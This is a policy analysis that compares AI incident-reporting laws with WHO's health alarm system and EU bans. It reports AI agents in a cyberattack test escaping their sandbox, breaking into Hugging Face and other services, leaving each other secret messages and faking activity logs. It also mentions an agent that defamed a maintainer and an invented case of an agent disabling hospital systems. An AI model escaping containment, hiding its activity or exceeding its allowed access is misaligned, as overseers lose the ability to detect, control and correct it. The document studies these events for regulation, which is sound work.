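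South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to set up a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and to send the results to the science ministry. The Act sets no deadline for reporting a particular incident.

| Rule | In force | Deadline for a first report | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 (models) | Since August 2025 | "Without undue delay" | AI Office; national authorities where appropriate |
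| EU Code of Practice (signatories only) | Since August 2025 | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The same |
| AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | From August 2026 on the Act's original timetable | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for most others | National market surveillance authority |
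| California, SB 53 | Since January 2026 | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; police or similar for the 24-hour report |
| New York, RAISE Act | From January 2027 | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| China, cybersecurity incident rules | Since November 2025 | 1 to 4 hours for most operators | Cyberspace or sector authorities, and police for critical infrastructure |
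| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Since January 2026 | None for single incidents | Ministry of Science and ICT |

### Few reports would reach another country

None of these laws requires an authority to pass a report to a government outside its own country or, in Europe, outside the EU. Article 78(5) of the AI Act allows the Commission and member states to share confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed a confidentiality agreement with them. SB 53 lets California pass individual reports to the federal government, the governor, the Legislature and other state agencies, but doesn't mention foreign governments.

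California will also publish an annual summary, which must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security, according to the text at CounselStack. Because the summary is anonymous and appears only once a year, it is of no use in an emergency. Arnold and Llerena say some state laws also restrict what a state may share from companies' assessments of their internal use of models. They find this odd, since those assessments may well contain the information that matters most to national security.

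Authorities that did exchange reports would have to compare them, but they do not agree on what an incident is. The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, has tried to standardize the terms. It calls an event an AI incident if it leads to harm and an AI hazard if it could plausibly do so. In 2025, its *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* listed 29 details that a report might contain, seven of them mandatory. A Korean official could read a Californian report in this format without guessing what the terms meant. But using the format is voluntary and it sets no deadlines, so it only helps once somebody has decided to send a report.

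### An invented incident

Suppose that on 1 February 2027, engineers at a large San Francisco developer discover that an agent running on their model has escaped from a test and shut down the appointment systems of two hospitals, one in Belgium and one in Canada. The engineers stop the agent within an hour, and the hospitals recover two days later. On day 6, the Belgian hospital tells the developer that a patient suffered a lasting injury because treatment was delayed. The developer has signed the EU code and accepts that its loss of control caused the injury.

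| Time after discovery | What authorities must have been told |
|---|---|
| 24 hours | Belgium's cybersecurity authority knows from the hospital that an attack took place, but not that an AI model was responsible. No AI regulator need know anything. |
| 72 hours | Belgium has a fuller report from the hospital. The AI Office has one only if the developer considered the disruption serious and irreversible. |
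| 15 days | The AI Office has known since day 5 and New York since day 9. California may have to wait until day 21. Nobody has had to tell Canada under any of these AI rules. |

The hospital must report under NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity law, which requires an early warning within 24 hours and a notification within 72. For several days, Belgian officials know about the damage and the developer knows the cause, but no rule requires them to share what they know. The American duties depend on an injury that the developer could not have seen from San Francisco. If no patient had been injured and the agent had not deceived its developer, no one would have had to report to any American authority.

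### Hugging Face: the victim raised the alarm

The real case was similar, except that nobody was hurt. OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one, could carry out cyberattacks. It had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work and confined the agents to an environment with no internet access. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test. About 700 agents took part, according to Mission Local's account of an investigation by the evaluation group METR.

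KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own testing. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible. In the five days between, a regulator relying on public statements would have known that an autonomous agent had attacked a major company, but not whose model it ran on or whether it was still active elsewhere. At the end of July, OpenAI disclosed that the agent had also got into four other services (Abdullahi, 2026, *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show*).

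Mission Local reports that OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May. A report to a government at that point might have prevented the attack, or it might have seemed too trivial for anyone to read closely. The outside investigators could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, and they agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem.

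In California, a deputy director of the Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The parts of the definition that require harm plainly did not apply. Arnold and Llerena, writing in July, thought every element of the deception clause was open to dispute. The agents had evaded OpenAI's restrictions, but it was unclear whether they had hidden the evasion. The test was meant to measure hacking ability, not to provoke an attack on a real company. The hardest element to prove was a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

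Later in August, METR reported that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. That makes it much easier to argue that there was deception than when the state reached its view. Nonetheless, the office later told Mission Local that SB 53 was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is a fair description of the law, but excluding this incident is an odd result for a law about losing control of AI. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier, stricter bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024.

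OpenAI had filed a serious incident report in Europe by early September, according to *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026). *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Part of the difficulty is probably that the Act's code gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, but such a breach is not among the four results listed in Article 3(49) of the Act. Developers may therefore have a deadline for reporting a break-in that does little measurable damage, but no clear duty to report it.

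OpenAI knew of its models' involvement by 21 July at the latest, so the code's five-day deadline passed no later than 26 July. The Commission's enforcement powers began a week after that. In October, 12 weeks after OpenAI's announcement, news emerged that the AI Office had sent formal questions to OpenAI, and to Anthropic about a model that had entered three outside organisations' systems. The office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report.

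The AI Office does sometimes learn of incidents without a formal report. In September, a Commission spokesperson said the office knew about another OpenAI incident, named after the software library RubyGems, and was in contact with the company. OpenAI had not filed a report on it, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Such contact may be enough for the AI Office, but other governments learn nothing from it unless someone tells them.

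Nearly all the reporting duties in the AI laws fall on developers, but in the Hugging Face, Grok and Fable 5 incidents, someone else raised the alarm first. Requiring cloud companies and large customers to report, or just giving them an address where they could send a warning, might have brought news sooner than a shorter deadline for developers.

### Eight criteria for escalation

Gomez and colleagues propose a different trigger, the escalation test from their paper, which has also appeared as *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*. It asks eight questions:

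1. Did an AI system help cause it?
2. Is it in scope? Military uses are not.
3. Does it involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the theft of a dangerous model's weights, or a system that has evaded its developer's control?
4. Is it part of a pattern that should be judged as a whole?
5. How severe is the harm, on a scale of one to five?
6. Could it spread in a way that requires containment in other countries?
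7. Has it done irreversible harm with consequences abroad?
8. Was it a near miss that points to weak safeguards elsewhere?

Answering yes to question 3 means immediate escalation, much as some named diseases must always be reported under the international health rules. The answers to questions 5 to 7 can also lead to escalation. A near miss leads at most to an alert.

The team worked through ten incidents with these questions:

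| Outcome | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate | State-backed hackers using Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage in several countries; Grok's sexualised images; signs of psychological harm among about 500,000 weekly ChatGPT users; an influence campaign funded by Russian military intelligence; disinformation planted online for AI models to learn from |
| Alert | An exposed database on Moltbook, a platform for AI agents; an agent that publicly defamed a software maintainer who had rejected its code |
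| Discard | An alleged ricin plot in India, where AI's role was unknown; Israeli military targeting systems; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn the authorities before a school shooting in Canada |

The Grok result shows why question 4 matters. No single image would have counted as an international emergency, but Grok was producing about 6,700 an hour at the peak, and the team judged the combined harm severe enough to count. The Israeli case would have been the most severe of the ten if the framework had covered military systems. The team wonders whether military cases should at least go to another body.

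The April version of the paper attributes missed incidents to three features of existing laws. First, they require reports only after harm is confirmed, but a developer that detects the theft of its model's weights can't see what the thief does next. Second, they treat each incident separately. Third, they use legal wording as a threshold, and an engineer working at night can't easily decide whether a chatbot has infringed "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights".

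A deeper problem, according to the paper, is that the definitions and data behind any threshold may be missing. No developer can see a pattern spread across several companies' models. The Russian campaign left no trace in any developer's systems, so better reporting duties for developers would not have helped to expose it. Intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors found it instead.

### How far to trust the walkthrough

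The same people wrote the criteria, chose the incidents, gathered the facts and decided the outcomes. They say they wanted to find weak points, and they found some. But a common framework needs officials in Seoul and Sacramento to reach the same answer from the same facts, and the exercise cannot show that they would.

The ten cases are also not all separate. The planted disinformation is one of the four linked incidents that make up the Russian influence campaign, so two of the five escalations overlap. None of the ten is a routine fault of the kind regulators would receive in large numbers, so the exercise gives no estimate of false alarms. The team also worked largely from public accounts written after the events, and an official on the first day would have had much less information.

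The Hugging Face break-in is a slightly fairer test, because it happened after the April version appeared. Question 3 does not clearly settle the case. The agents had evaded OpenAI's control, but the EU code describes loss of control as a situation in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, and OpenAI still held the models' weights and ran the computers. The team rated the case of the agent that defamed a software maintainer as only an alert, although it classed that as loss of control too. I expect two careful officials would disagree about Hugging Face, one choosing escalation and the other an alert. Other governments would have learned more from either result than they did from California's law.

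A better trial would give the same short case files to officials in several countries who had no part in the design. It would include many routine incidents and release the facts in the order they became known.

### The costs of reporting early

Early reports will often be false alarms, but a mistaken report does less harm than a mistaken ban because it takes no model away from anyone. If ten large developers each sent two short notices a week, nearly all of them unimportant, officials would receive 1,040 a year. Spending two hours on each would take 2,080 hours, a little more than one full-time job. The bigger danger is that officials stop reading carefully, which a simple ranking by severity would help prevent.

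Developers may worry more about what a government will do with a notice. In June, Amazon's warning led to a worldwide shutdown in about a day. That gives companies a reason to finish their own investigations before telling anyone, although a short deadline is meant to get them to report sooner. Governments could ease the worry by promising to respond to a first notice with questions, and to require further evidence before issuing an order unless the danger is immediate.

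Trade secrets are a weaker objection to a first notice than to a full report. Another government mainly needs to know which model was involved, roughly what happened, whether it is still happening and whom to call. None of that reveals how a company trains its models. Arnold and Llerena suggest sending a simple notice first and the details later where a fuller report would get in the way of fixing the problem. They think many incidents, including the one at Hugging Face, could have more relaxed deadlines. Relaxed deadlines may be right for learning lessons, but they suit emergencies less well, since nobody outside could be sure during those five days in July that the danger was over.

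Fear of liability is harder to dismiss, because a lawyer at another developer could reasonably conclude from OpenAI's experience that staying silent is safer than reporting. After OpenAI's announcement, 15 state attorneys general told it to preserve its records, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that California opened an investigation in September and followed it with a subpoena. In November the state sued, blaming the hack on a lack of safeguards, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026).

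So far, though, Anthropic and Meta have followed OpenAI in disclosing incidents of their own. OpenAI also asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It may have wanted goodwill, but a company that has already disclosed also gains when its rivals must do the same, because the companies that share most under a voluntary system attract the most scrutiny, as Arnold and Llerena observe.

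Aviation handles this by separating safety investigations from questions of blame. An AI law could do this in part by barring prosecutors from using the first notice as evidence, while letting them bring a case over the conduct itself. Under such a law, Hugging Face could still seek damages, and OpenAI would have had less reason to wait.

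## What have health emergencies shown about international alarms?

The current International Health Regulations, which took effect in 2007, require 197 states to report dangerous disease outbreaks. The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, runs the alarm system they created. About a dozen serious outbreaks have tested that system, and it has failed in three ways: sometimes the news reached WHO late, sometimes WHO had the news but was slow to raise the alarm, and sometimes WHO raised the alarm in good time but each country did as it liked.

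### From a local outbreak to a global alarm

Officials who learn of an unusual outbreak in their country must assess it with a flowchart. According to WHO's *Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations (2005)*, four diseases require notification in all circumstances. They are smallpox, wild polio, SARS and any new subtype of human influenza, and a single case is enough. For other events, the flowchart asks four questions:

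1. Is the effect on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade because of it?

A country that answers yes to any two of the four questions must notify WHO within 24 hours. The fourth question is strange because a government that fears its neighbours will close their borders has a reason not to report, yet that same fear counts towards its duty to do so.

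The 24-hour deadline for notification starts only when officials finish their assessment. Under the regulations, every country should be able to assess an urgent report within 48 hours, but the article on notification sets no such limit. WHO (2023) published proposals from India, Malaysia, New Zealand, Russia and the United States to add a 48-hour limit for assessment to that article. The version that states adopted in 2024, reproduced by the Council of the European Union, still sets only the 24-hour deadline after assessment.

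WHO can act on news reports, doctors' messages or any other unofficial source without waiting for a government to notify it. It can then ask the government concerned to verify the information, and the government must give a first reply within 24 hours. If the government refuses to cooperate and the risk is great enough, WHO can tell other countries what it knows.

WHO's Director-General then decides whether the event is a "public health emergency of international concern". WHO's *International Health Regulations (IHR 2005)* (2005) defines this as an extraordinary event that endangers other countries through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response. A committee of outside experts gives advice, but the Director-General makes the final decision.

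After a declaration, WHO issues temporary, non-binding recommendations, which lapse after three months unless it renews them. A country may impose stricter measures if it has scientific grounds, and must explain them to WHO within 48 hours if they seriously disrupt travel or trade. WHO cannot overrule or fine a country whose explanation is poor. The regulations therefore require countries to notify WHO and let WHO decide when to declare an emergency, but give it no power over the response.

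### Months between the first notice and the alarm

| Outbreak | Officially announced | WHO declares an emergency | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ebola, West Africa | 23 March 2014 | 8 August 2014 | 138 |
| Ebola, eastern Congo | 1 August 2018 | 17 July 2019 | 350 |
| COVID-19 | 31 December 2019 | 30 January 2020 | 30 |
| Ebola, Congo and Uganda | 15 May 2026 | 17 May 2026 | 2 |

Guinea reported Ebola in March 2014. In June, the charity Médecins Sans Frontières said the epidemic was out of control. WHO staff discussed declaring an emergency that month but worried about angering the affected countries and hurting their economies, according to internal documents that the Associated Press obtained. By the time WHO declared one in August, countries had counted 1,711 cases and 932 deaths. Think Global Health's *Charting Ebola Responses* reports a final total of more than 28,600 cases and 11,325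 deaths, so about 94 per cent of the cases came after the declaration.

An independent panel commissioned by WHO and chaired by Barbara Stocking reported in July 2015 that WHO's delay in declaring an emergency over Ebola was unjustifiable. It also found that nearly a quarter of WHO's member states had imposed travel bans or other measures that WHO had not advised. The panel proposed an intermediate level of alert so that WHO could call for help without declaring a full emergency.

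Four years later, the delay was even longer. The emergency committee for the outbreak in eastern Congo met three times without recommending a declaration, and changed its mind only after a case appeared in Goma, a city of more than a million people on the Rwandan border.

The COVID-19 committee first met on 22 and 23 January 2020 and could not agree on either day whether to declare an emergency. Several members thought it was too early, given that the only options were an emergency or no emergency. The committee agreed on a declaration a week later, by which time confirmed cases had risen from 581 to 7,818, partly because of wider testing. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, led by the former heads of government Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, concluded in 2021 that the outbreak had probably met the criteria for an emergency by the first meeting.

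The panel also found that most countries did little after the declaration, and it called February 2020 a lost month. A declaration a week earlier would therefore have helped only if governments had acted on it, and the evidence that they would have is weak.

WHO has also been accused of overreacting. In April 2009, it declared an emergency over swine flu within days of the first reports. The disease proved milder than many experts had feared, and governments had bought far more vaccine than they needed. In 2010, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a human rights body, accused WHO and national governments of causing unjustified fear and wasting public money. A review under the regulations found no evidence of wrongdoing, but the criticism may well have made WHO more cautious in 2014.

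### A fast alarm about an old outbreak

In May 2026, WHO acted much faster. The national laboratory in Kinshasa confirmed an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a rare species of Ebola virus, on Friday 15 May. Early on Sunday, Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared an emergency. He told reporters that no Director-General had declared one before convening the committee (WHO, 2026). The committee met on Tuesday and agreed with him.

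Tedros had only eight laboratory-confirmed cases in Congo and two in Uganda when he made the decision. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) explains why he thought this was enough. Eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, a rate that suggested many more infections than anyone had counted. The two patients in Kampala had no apparent link to each other, which suggested that the virus had crossed the border more than once. WHO acknowledged that it did not know how many people were infected or how far the virus had spread, and it treated this uncertainty as one reason to act.

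Even so, the alarm came late. WHO Africa's *Ebola Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* states that WHO was first alerted on 5 May, after reports that four health workers had died within four days. The virus had probably been spreading since March, according to Reuters' *Ebola likely circulating in Congo for 2 months* (2026), and four weeks passed between the first known patient's symptoms and laboratory confirmation. These delays did not necessarily break the 24-hour rule, because officials cannot assess an outbreak they have not noticed.

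By 17 November, Congo had 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). That is more than three times as many cases as in the 2018–20 outbreak, when WHO took almost a year to declare an emergency. The comparison is unfair in some ways, because Bundibugyo virus has no approved vaccine like the effective one health workers had in 2018, and fighting has kept medical teams out of some areas. Still, the speed of a declaration evidently matters less than how long the virus has already been spreading.

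WHO's right to use unofficial reports is meant to shorten this first delay. It helped in December 2019, when WHO's office in China found a notice about pneumonia cases on the website of Wuhan's health commission. WHO asked for verification on 1 January and got an answer on 3 January, which was late under the regulations. The right is less useful where nobody has written anything down. *The New Amendments to the International Health Regulations (77th WHA, 2024)* (Berman and Sharma, 2024) lists a related weakness of the 2005 rules: they do not cover "deep prevention", meaning work to stop new diseases from reaching people.

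### South Africa reported Omicron and lost its flights

On 24 November 2021, South Africa told WHO about a new variant of the COVID-19 virus, later named Omicron. Its scientists had spotted the variant within about two weeks of collecting the first known samples. Britain announced a ban on flights from six southern African countries the next evening. On 26 November, the EU agreed on travel restrictions and the United States announced its own. South Africa's foreign ministry called the bans "akin to punishing South Africa for its advanced genomic sequencing".

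The bans probably achieved little. Dutch laboratories later found Omicron in samples from 19 and 23 November, so it was in Europe before South Africa reported it. Britain took all the African countries off its list in mid-December. The United States lifted its ban on 31 December, when Omicron already accounted for most American infections.

Countries that depart from WHO's advice are not always wrong. In January 2020, WHO's committee recommended no travel restrictions over COVID-19. The United States announced limits on travellers from China the next day, and by 27 February, 38 countries had reported similar measures to WHO. New Zealand and Australia, which later closed their borders almost completely, had far fewer deaths in the first two years than most rich countries. But both are islands and also had strict quarantine, so their success is weak evidence of whether a ban aimed at one country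 works after a virus has spread.

In 2026, countries again restricted travel against WHO's advice. WHO had said that no country should close its borders or restrict travel and trade over the Ebola outbreak, because people would then use informal crossings where nobody could screen them. *Africa CDC Chief Condemns Ebola Travel Restrictions and Broken Aid Promises* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that the United States was the first to ban travellers from Congo, Uganda and South Sudan, and that Canada, the Bahamas, Jordan and Bahrain followed. By 28 May, 15 countries had some form of restriction, and South Sudan had still not had a case.

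Other governments, including those of India, Thailand and Mexico, preferred to screen passengers at airports, according to The Eastleigh Voice's *WHO Africa warns against blanket travel bans, border closures in Ebola response*. In its statement on the *U.S. Travel Restrictions Related to the Bundibugyo Ebola Outbreak*, Africa CDC, the African Union's health agency, stressed how quickly and openly it had acted. Tedros warned at the end of May that bans could discourage countries from being transparent, according to Anadolu Agency's *World Health Organisation chief warns countries against travel restrictions due to Ebola* (2026).

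A little algebra shows how strong this discouragement can be. Let B be what the bans cost a country that reports, and H the value of the help it receives. If the country stays silent, somebody else reveals the outbreak with probability q, and the country then suffers both the bans and an extra penalty, R, for having hidden it. Silence therefore costs q × (B + R) on average, while reporting costs B − H. A government that cares only about these costs will report when:

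H + qR > (1 − q)B

If B is 100, H is 10 and R is 20, all invented values, the government reports only if the chance of exposure is above 75 per cent. Doubling the help lowers this threshold to 67 per cent. Halving the damage from the bans instead lowers it to 57 per cent.

The formula leaves out a lot, including deaths at home from a hidden outbreak and the honesty of many officials. South Africa also had little to gain from silence, since laboratories in Botswana and Hong Kong had found the same variant. But the formula suggests why reporting duties work badly on their own. WHO's use of unofficial sources raises q, and emergency aid raises H, but the regulations do very little about B, which other governments control.

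### One vaccine and one review, but many different pauses

In March 2021, European governments had to decide whether to keep using AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine, a decision much closer to the ones that AI regulators face. The vaccine was a company's product that millions of people were using, there were signs that it might be dangerous, and any government could stop using it within hours. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which had assessed the vaccine for the whole EU, was reviewing reports of blood clots, but each country ran its own vaccination programme.

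| Country | Stopped | Restarted |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 11 March | Never; dropped the vaccine on 14 April |
| Norway | 11 March | Never; dropped it on 12 May |
| Germany | 15 March | 19 March |
| Italy | 15 March | 19 March |
| France | 15 March | 19 March, for people aged 55 and over |
| Spain | 15 March | 24 March |
| Sweden | 16 March | 25 March, for people aged 65 and over |
| Finland | 19 March | 29 March, for people aged 65 and over |
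| Belgium | Did not stop | |

The EMA reported on 18 March that the benefits of the vaccine outweighed its risks, though it could not rule out a link with some very rare clots. Germany, Italy and France started using it again the next day, the same day that Finland stopped using it.

Germany had a serious reason to stop using the vaccine. Its vaccine regulator had seen seven cases of a rare clot in the brain among 1.6 million vaccinated people, when it would normally expect about one. If the true average were one, the chance of seeing seven or more would be about 1 in 12,000. That figure overstates the evidence somewhat, because regulators watch for many conditions in many countries and will sometimes see a cluster by chance. But the suspicion proved correct, and on 7 April the EMA said the clots should be listed as a very rare side effect. It had examined 86 cases, 18 of them fatal, among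 about 25 million people who had received the vaccine.

Some other governments seem to have suspended the vaccine mainly because Germany had. Nicola Magrini, the head of Italy's medicines agency, told *la Repubblica* that Italy's suspension was a political choice, made after several other European countries had done the same. Anyone who counted each pause as a separate judgement about the evidence would have greatly overestimated how much evidence there was.

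The pauses also delayed protection while Europe was in the middle of a wave of infections. Faranda and colleagues (2021) roughly estimated that interrupting vaccination in France and Italy would cause many more deaths than the clots would, even on pessimistic assumptions about the side effects. But young people were at lower risk from COVID-19 and, it later appeared, at higher risk from the clots, so restarting only for older people, as France did, was probably better than either a full ban or no change.

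YouGov polled people in late February, before the pauses, and in mid-March, during them. The share who thought the vaccine was safe fell from 59 to 38 per cent in Spain and from 54 to 36 per cent in Italy. In France, where trust was already low, 61 per cent called it unsafe by mid-March. In Britain, which kept using the vaccine, 77 per cent still thought it was safe. Opinions of the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines barely changed.

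These polls cannot separate the effect of the pauses from the effect of the news about clots, which people would have heard anyway. Britain is also a poor comparison, because many people there regarded the vaccine as a national achievement. The figures do show that confidence fell sharply within a few weeks and that the damage was mostly limited to one product. A government can quickly lift a four-day pause, but it cannot make people want the product again.

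### Governments added a higher alarm level and kept their travel bans

WHO's members adopted amendments to the regulations on 1 June 2024, after considering more than 300 proposals. The amendments took effect on 19 September 2025. They require each country to name a national authority to coordinate its work under the regulations. They also create a committee of member states to discuss how well the regulations are working, and commit WHO to helping poorer countries obtain vaccines and other products in an emergency.

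The best-known change is a new top level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", for the most disruptive outbreaks of infectious disease. Reviewers had asked for a level below a full emergency, so that WHO could warn countries sooner. States rejected an "early action alert" of this kind and added a level above a full emergency instead. The new level does not help when a committee thinks it is too early to declare any emergency. In May 2026, Tedros said that the Ebola outbreak was not a pandemic emergency.

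The amendments also did little about travel bans. Several proposals would have limited a country's freedom to go beyond WHO's advice. Only one made it into the final text, and it lets the Director-General help the countries involved talk to each other.

Eleven states rejected the amendments: Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, Israel, Italy, the Netherlands, the Philippines and the United States. The older rules still apply to them. Seven said they needed parliamentary approval first and would then withdraw their objections. The other four, Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States, appear to object on political grounds.

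In HHS's *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025), the American government said it rejected the amendments because they would let WHO order lockdowns and travel restrictions worldwide. Lawrence Gostin, a law professor who helped draft the regulations, replied that nothing in the US health secretary's account was true, according to Health Policy Watch's *WHO Head*. The events of May 2026 support Gostin. WHO advised every country not to restrict travel, but 15 countries restricted it anyway, and WHO could only ask them to reconsider.

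A separate treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, is unfinished. The World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO's members, adopted its main text on 20 May 2025, but countries cannot sign it until they agree on an annex about sharing pathogens. Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens and get fair access to the vaccines and drugs that companies develop from them. The annex would raise H, the reward for coming forward in the formula above.

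Negotiators missed their first target for finishing the annex, the May 2026 assembly. In September they were still discussing which pathogens it should cover and which laboratories and databases should take part, according to Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026). The new target is May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

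### Which of these failures would an AI alarm repeat?

Reports of AI incidents are likely to come late too. Most AI reporting deadlines, like the 24-hour deadline in the health rules, start only once somebody has recognised the incident. The developer of a hosted model can search its records for earlier misuse, whereas a clinic in eastern Congo can't go back and test patients it has already sent home. But the records help only if the developer searches them, and nobody has such records for an open-weight model running on private computers.

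WHO's right to question governments about unofficial reports would be worth copying for AI. In the five days between Hugging Face's announcement and OpenAI's in July 2026, an international body with a similar right could have asked the home government of each leading developer whether the agent belonged to that developer, and expected a first answer within 24 hours. The answers might not have revealed whose agent it was, because OpenAI may not have known yet, but the question would at least have made every developer check.

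A late declaration would matter less for a hosted model than for a virus. A developer can often disable its own model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, whereas responding to a virus requires action by thousands of hospitals, airports and ministries, which a formal alarm helps to mobilise. A formal alarm becomes important for a model when the developer and its home state refuse to act, or when the model's weights are already on computers in many countries. An open-weight model resembles a virus in that second respect, although it spreads only when people choose to copy it.

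The off switch also means that a false alarm can do harm faster. When WHO exaggerates a risk, governments may waste money on vaccines or close their borders, but they take those steps one at a time. A mistaken order to the developer of a hosted model can take a useful tool away from everyone the same day. The intermediate alarm level that health reviewers wanted is therefore even more necessary for AI. The "alert" in the escalation test by Gomez and colleagues is one example of such a level.

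Uneven action is the failure that applies most directly to AI. European governments all had access to the European Medicines Agency's (EMA) findings on the AstraZeneca vaccine, but they still stopped and restarted its use on different days for different age groups. Regulators with a shared report on an AI model would probably do the same unless they had agreed in advance what to do while experts were still writing it. They could all pause the model for a few days, or all leave it running with extra safeguards. In March 2021, either rule would have lasted only the week from Denmark's decision to the EMA's report, and people everywhere would have received the same message. The choice should depend on how much harm the model could do in that week, which is much greater if it helps with a biological weapon than if it gives rude answers.

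Prompt reporting could also lead to punishment in AI, though mainly for companies. South Africa found Omicron first partly because it monitored for new variants well, yet travel bans fell on southern Africa while the variant was already spreading in Europe. Similarly, a developer that tests its models thoroughly and reports a jailbreak could lose its product while less careful rivals keep selling models with the same weakness. Something close to this happened to Fable 5 in June, although the warning came from Amazon rather than Anthropic.

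Governments have more control over this punishment for reporting with AI than they do in health. WHO cannot stop 15 countries from banning travellers, but a regulator that receives a report about one model can have the same test run on competing models before ordering anything. With hosted models, that takes hours or days. If the competing models fail too, the regulator has a reason to ask all the companies for a fix, and the company that reported first does not suffer alone.

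## Can one country's emergency measure bind the others?

When Denmark and Germany suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine, every other European government decided for itself whether to follow. Under mutual recognition, those governments would have had to apply the first suspension. The EU has such a rule for AI systems, but it is slow, and since July 2026 it has excluded most of the products that leading AI companies build on their own models. Outside the EU, no government appears to have promised to apply another country's ban on an AI model.

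### Accepting a foreign approval and accepting a foreign ban

Mutual recognition is mostly used to open markets. In the EU, a company with approval for a medicine in one member state can ask others to recognise it. They have 90 days to decide, and they may refuse only if they see a potential serious risk to public health. By contrast, a country that urgently suspends a medicine must tell the others by the next working day, but they don't have to suspend it too. Instead, the notice leads to a joint review by the European Medicines Agency.

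A government can reasonably accept foreign approvals but refuse foreign bans. Doctors and customers can ignore a newly approved product, but a ban takes away something people already use, and the loss may be greater in a country that copies the ban than in the one that first imposed it. The United States withdrew the painkiller metamizole in 1977 because it can cause a rare and sometimes fatal blood disorder. Doctors in Germany and Spain still prescribe it widely, partly because other painkillers also have risks, such as stomach bleeding.

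With AI, a host state might have the opposite preference. The home state has an economic interest in calling its own companies' models safe, so its approval is weak evidence of safety and its ban is stronger evidence of danger. In June, few allied leaders disputed that Claude Fable 5 might be dangerous. A host state's ban on a foreign model is harder to interpret because it may protect a local rival. American officials would probably suspect that motive if a European country banned an American model, even if the evidence of danger were good.

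Most countries let developers release an AI model without a licence, so a regulator notified of a foreign ban usually has no earlier approval to reconsider and may never have examined the model. Medicines are different, because a country that approved a medicine on another regulator's advice has an obvious reason to review that approval when the other regulator changes its mind.

### From a national ban to an EU-wide one

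The EU's procedure starts with a market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products already on sale. The European Commission's *Article 79*, from its online edition of the AI Act, sets out the steps:

1. The authority has sufficient reason to think that an AI system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, and evaluates whether the system complies with the Act.
2. If the system breaks the Act, the authority orders the company to fix, withdraw or recall it by a deadline of at most 15 working days.
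3. If the company does not do enough, the authority restricts or bans the system in its own country. This measure is provisional, and the authority must notify the Commission and the other member states.
4. The others have three months to object, or 30 days if the system breaks one of the Act's outright prohibitions.
5. If nobody objects, the measure counts as justified, and the other authorities must restrict the system in their own markets.

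If another national authority objects to the measure, the dispute goes to the European Commission, which can also step in by itself if it thinks the measure breaks EU law. Under Article 81 of the EU AI Act, the Commission must decide within six months of the original notice, or within 60 days for a prohibited practice. If it finds the measure justified, every member state must restrict the system. Otherwise, the first country must withdraw the measure.

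Suppose an authority finds a breach on day 0 and gives the company the full 15 working days:

| | Ordinary breach | Prohibited practice |
|---|---|---|
| Ban in the first country | Day 21 | Day 21 |
| Duty on the others, if nobody objects | About day 112 | Day 51 |
| Duty on the others, if somebody objects and the Commission agrees with the ban | Up to about day 204 | Up to day 81 |

These times leave out the evaluation, which has no fixed time limit. The authority can shorten the first three weeks by setting an earlier deadline, but it cannot shorten the period for objections. Even the faster track would take longer than the 19.5 days it took all 27 regulators to act separately in the first section's example, where each took five days on average.

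Other rules make the delay less serious than it looks. A company that corrects a fault must correct it in every affected system it has supplied in the EU, so a company that complies with the first order fixes the problem across the EU without waiting for 26 more. Under the EU's general law on market surveillance (EUR-Lex, 2024), once one authority decides that a product breaks the rules, the others must presume that it does, and may depart from that presumption only after their own investigation. They can also reuse the first authority's evidence without further formalities. A willing regulator can therefore follow within days, and the long wait mainly protects regulators that are reluctant to act.

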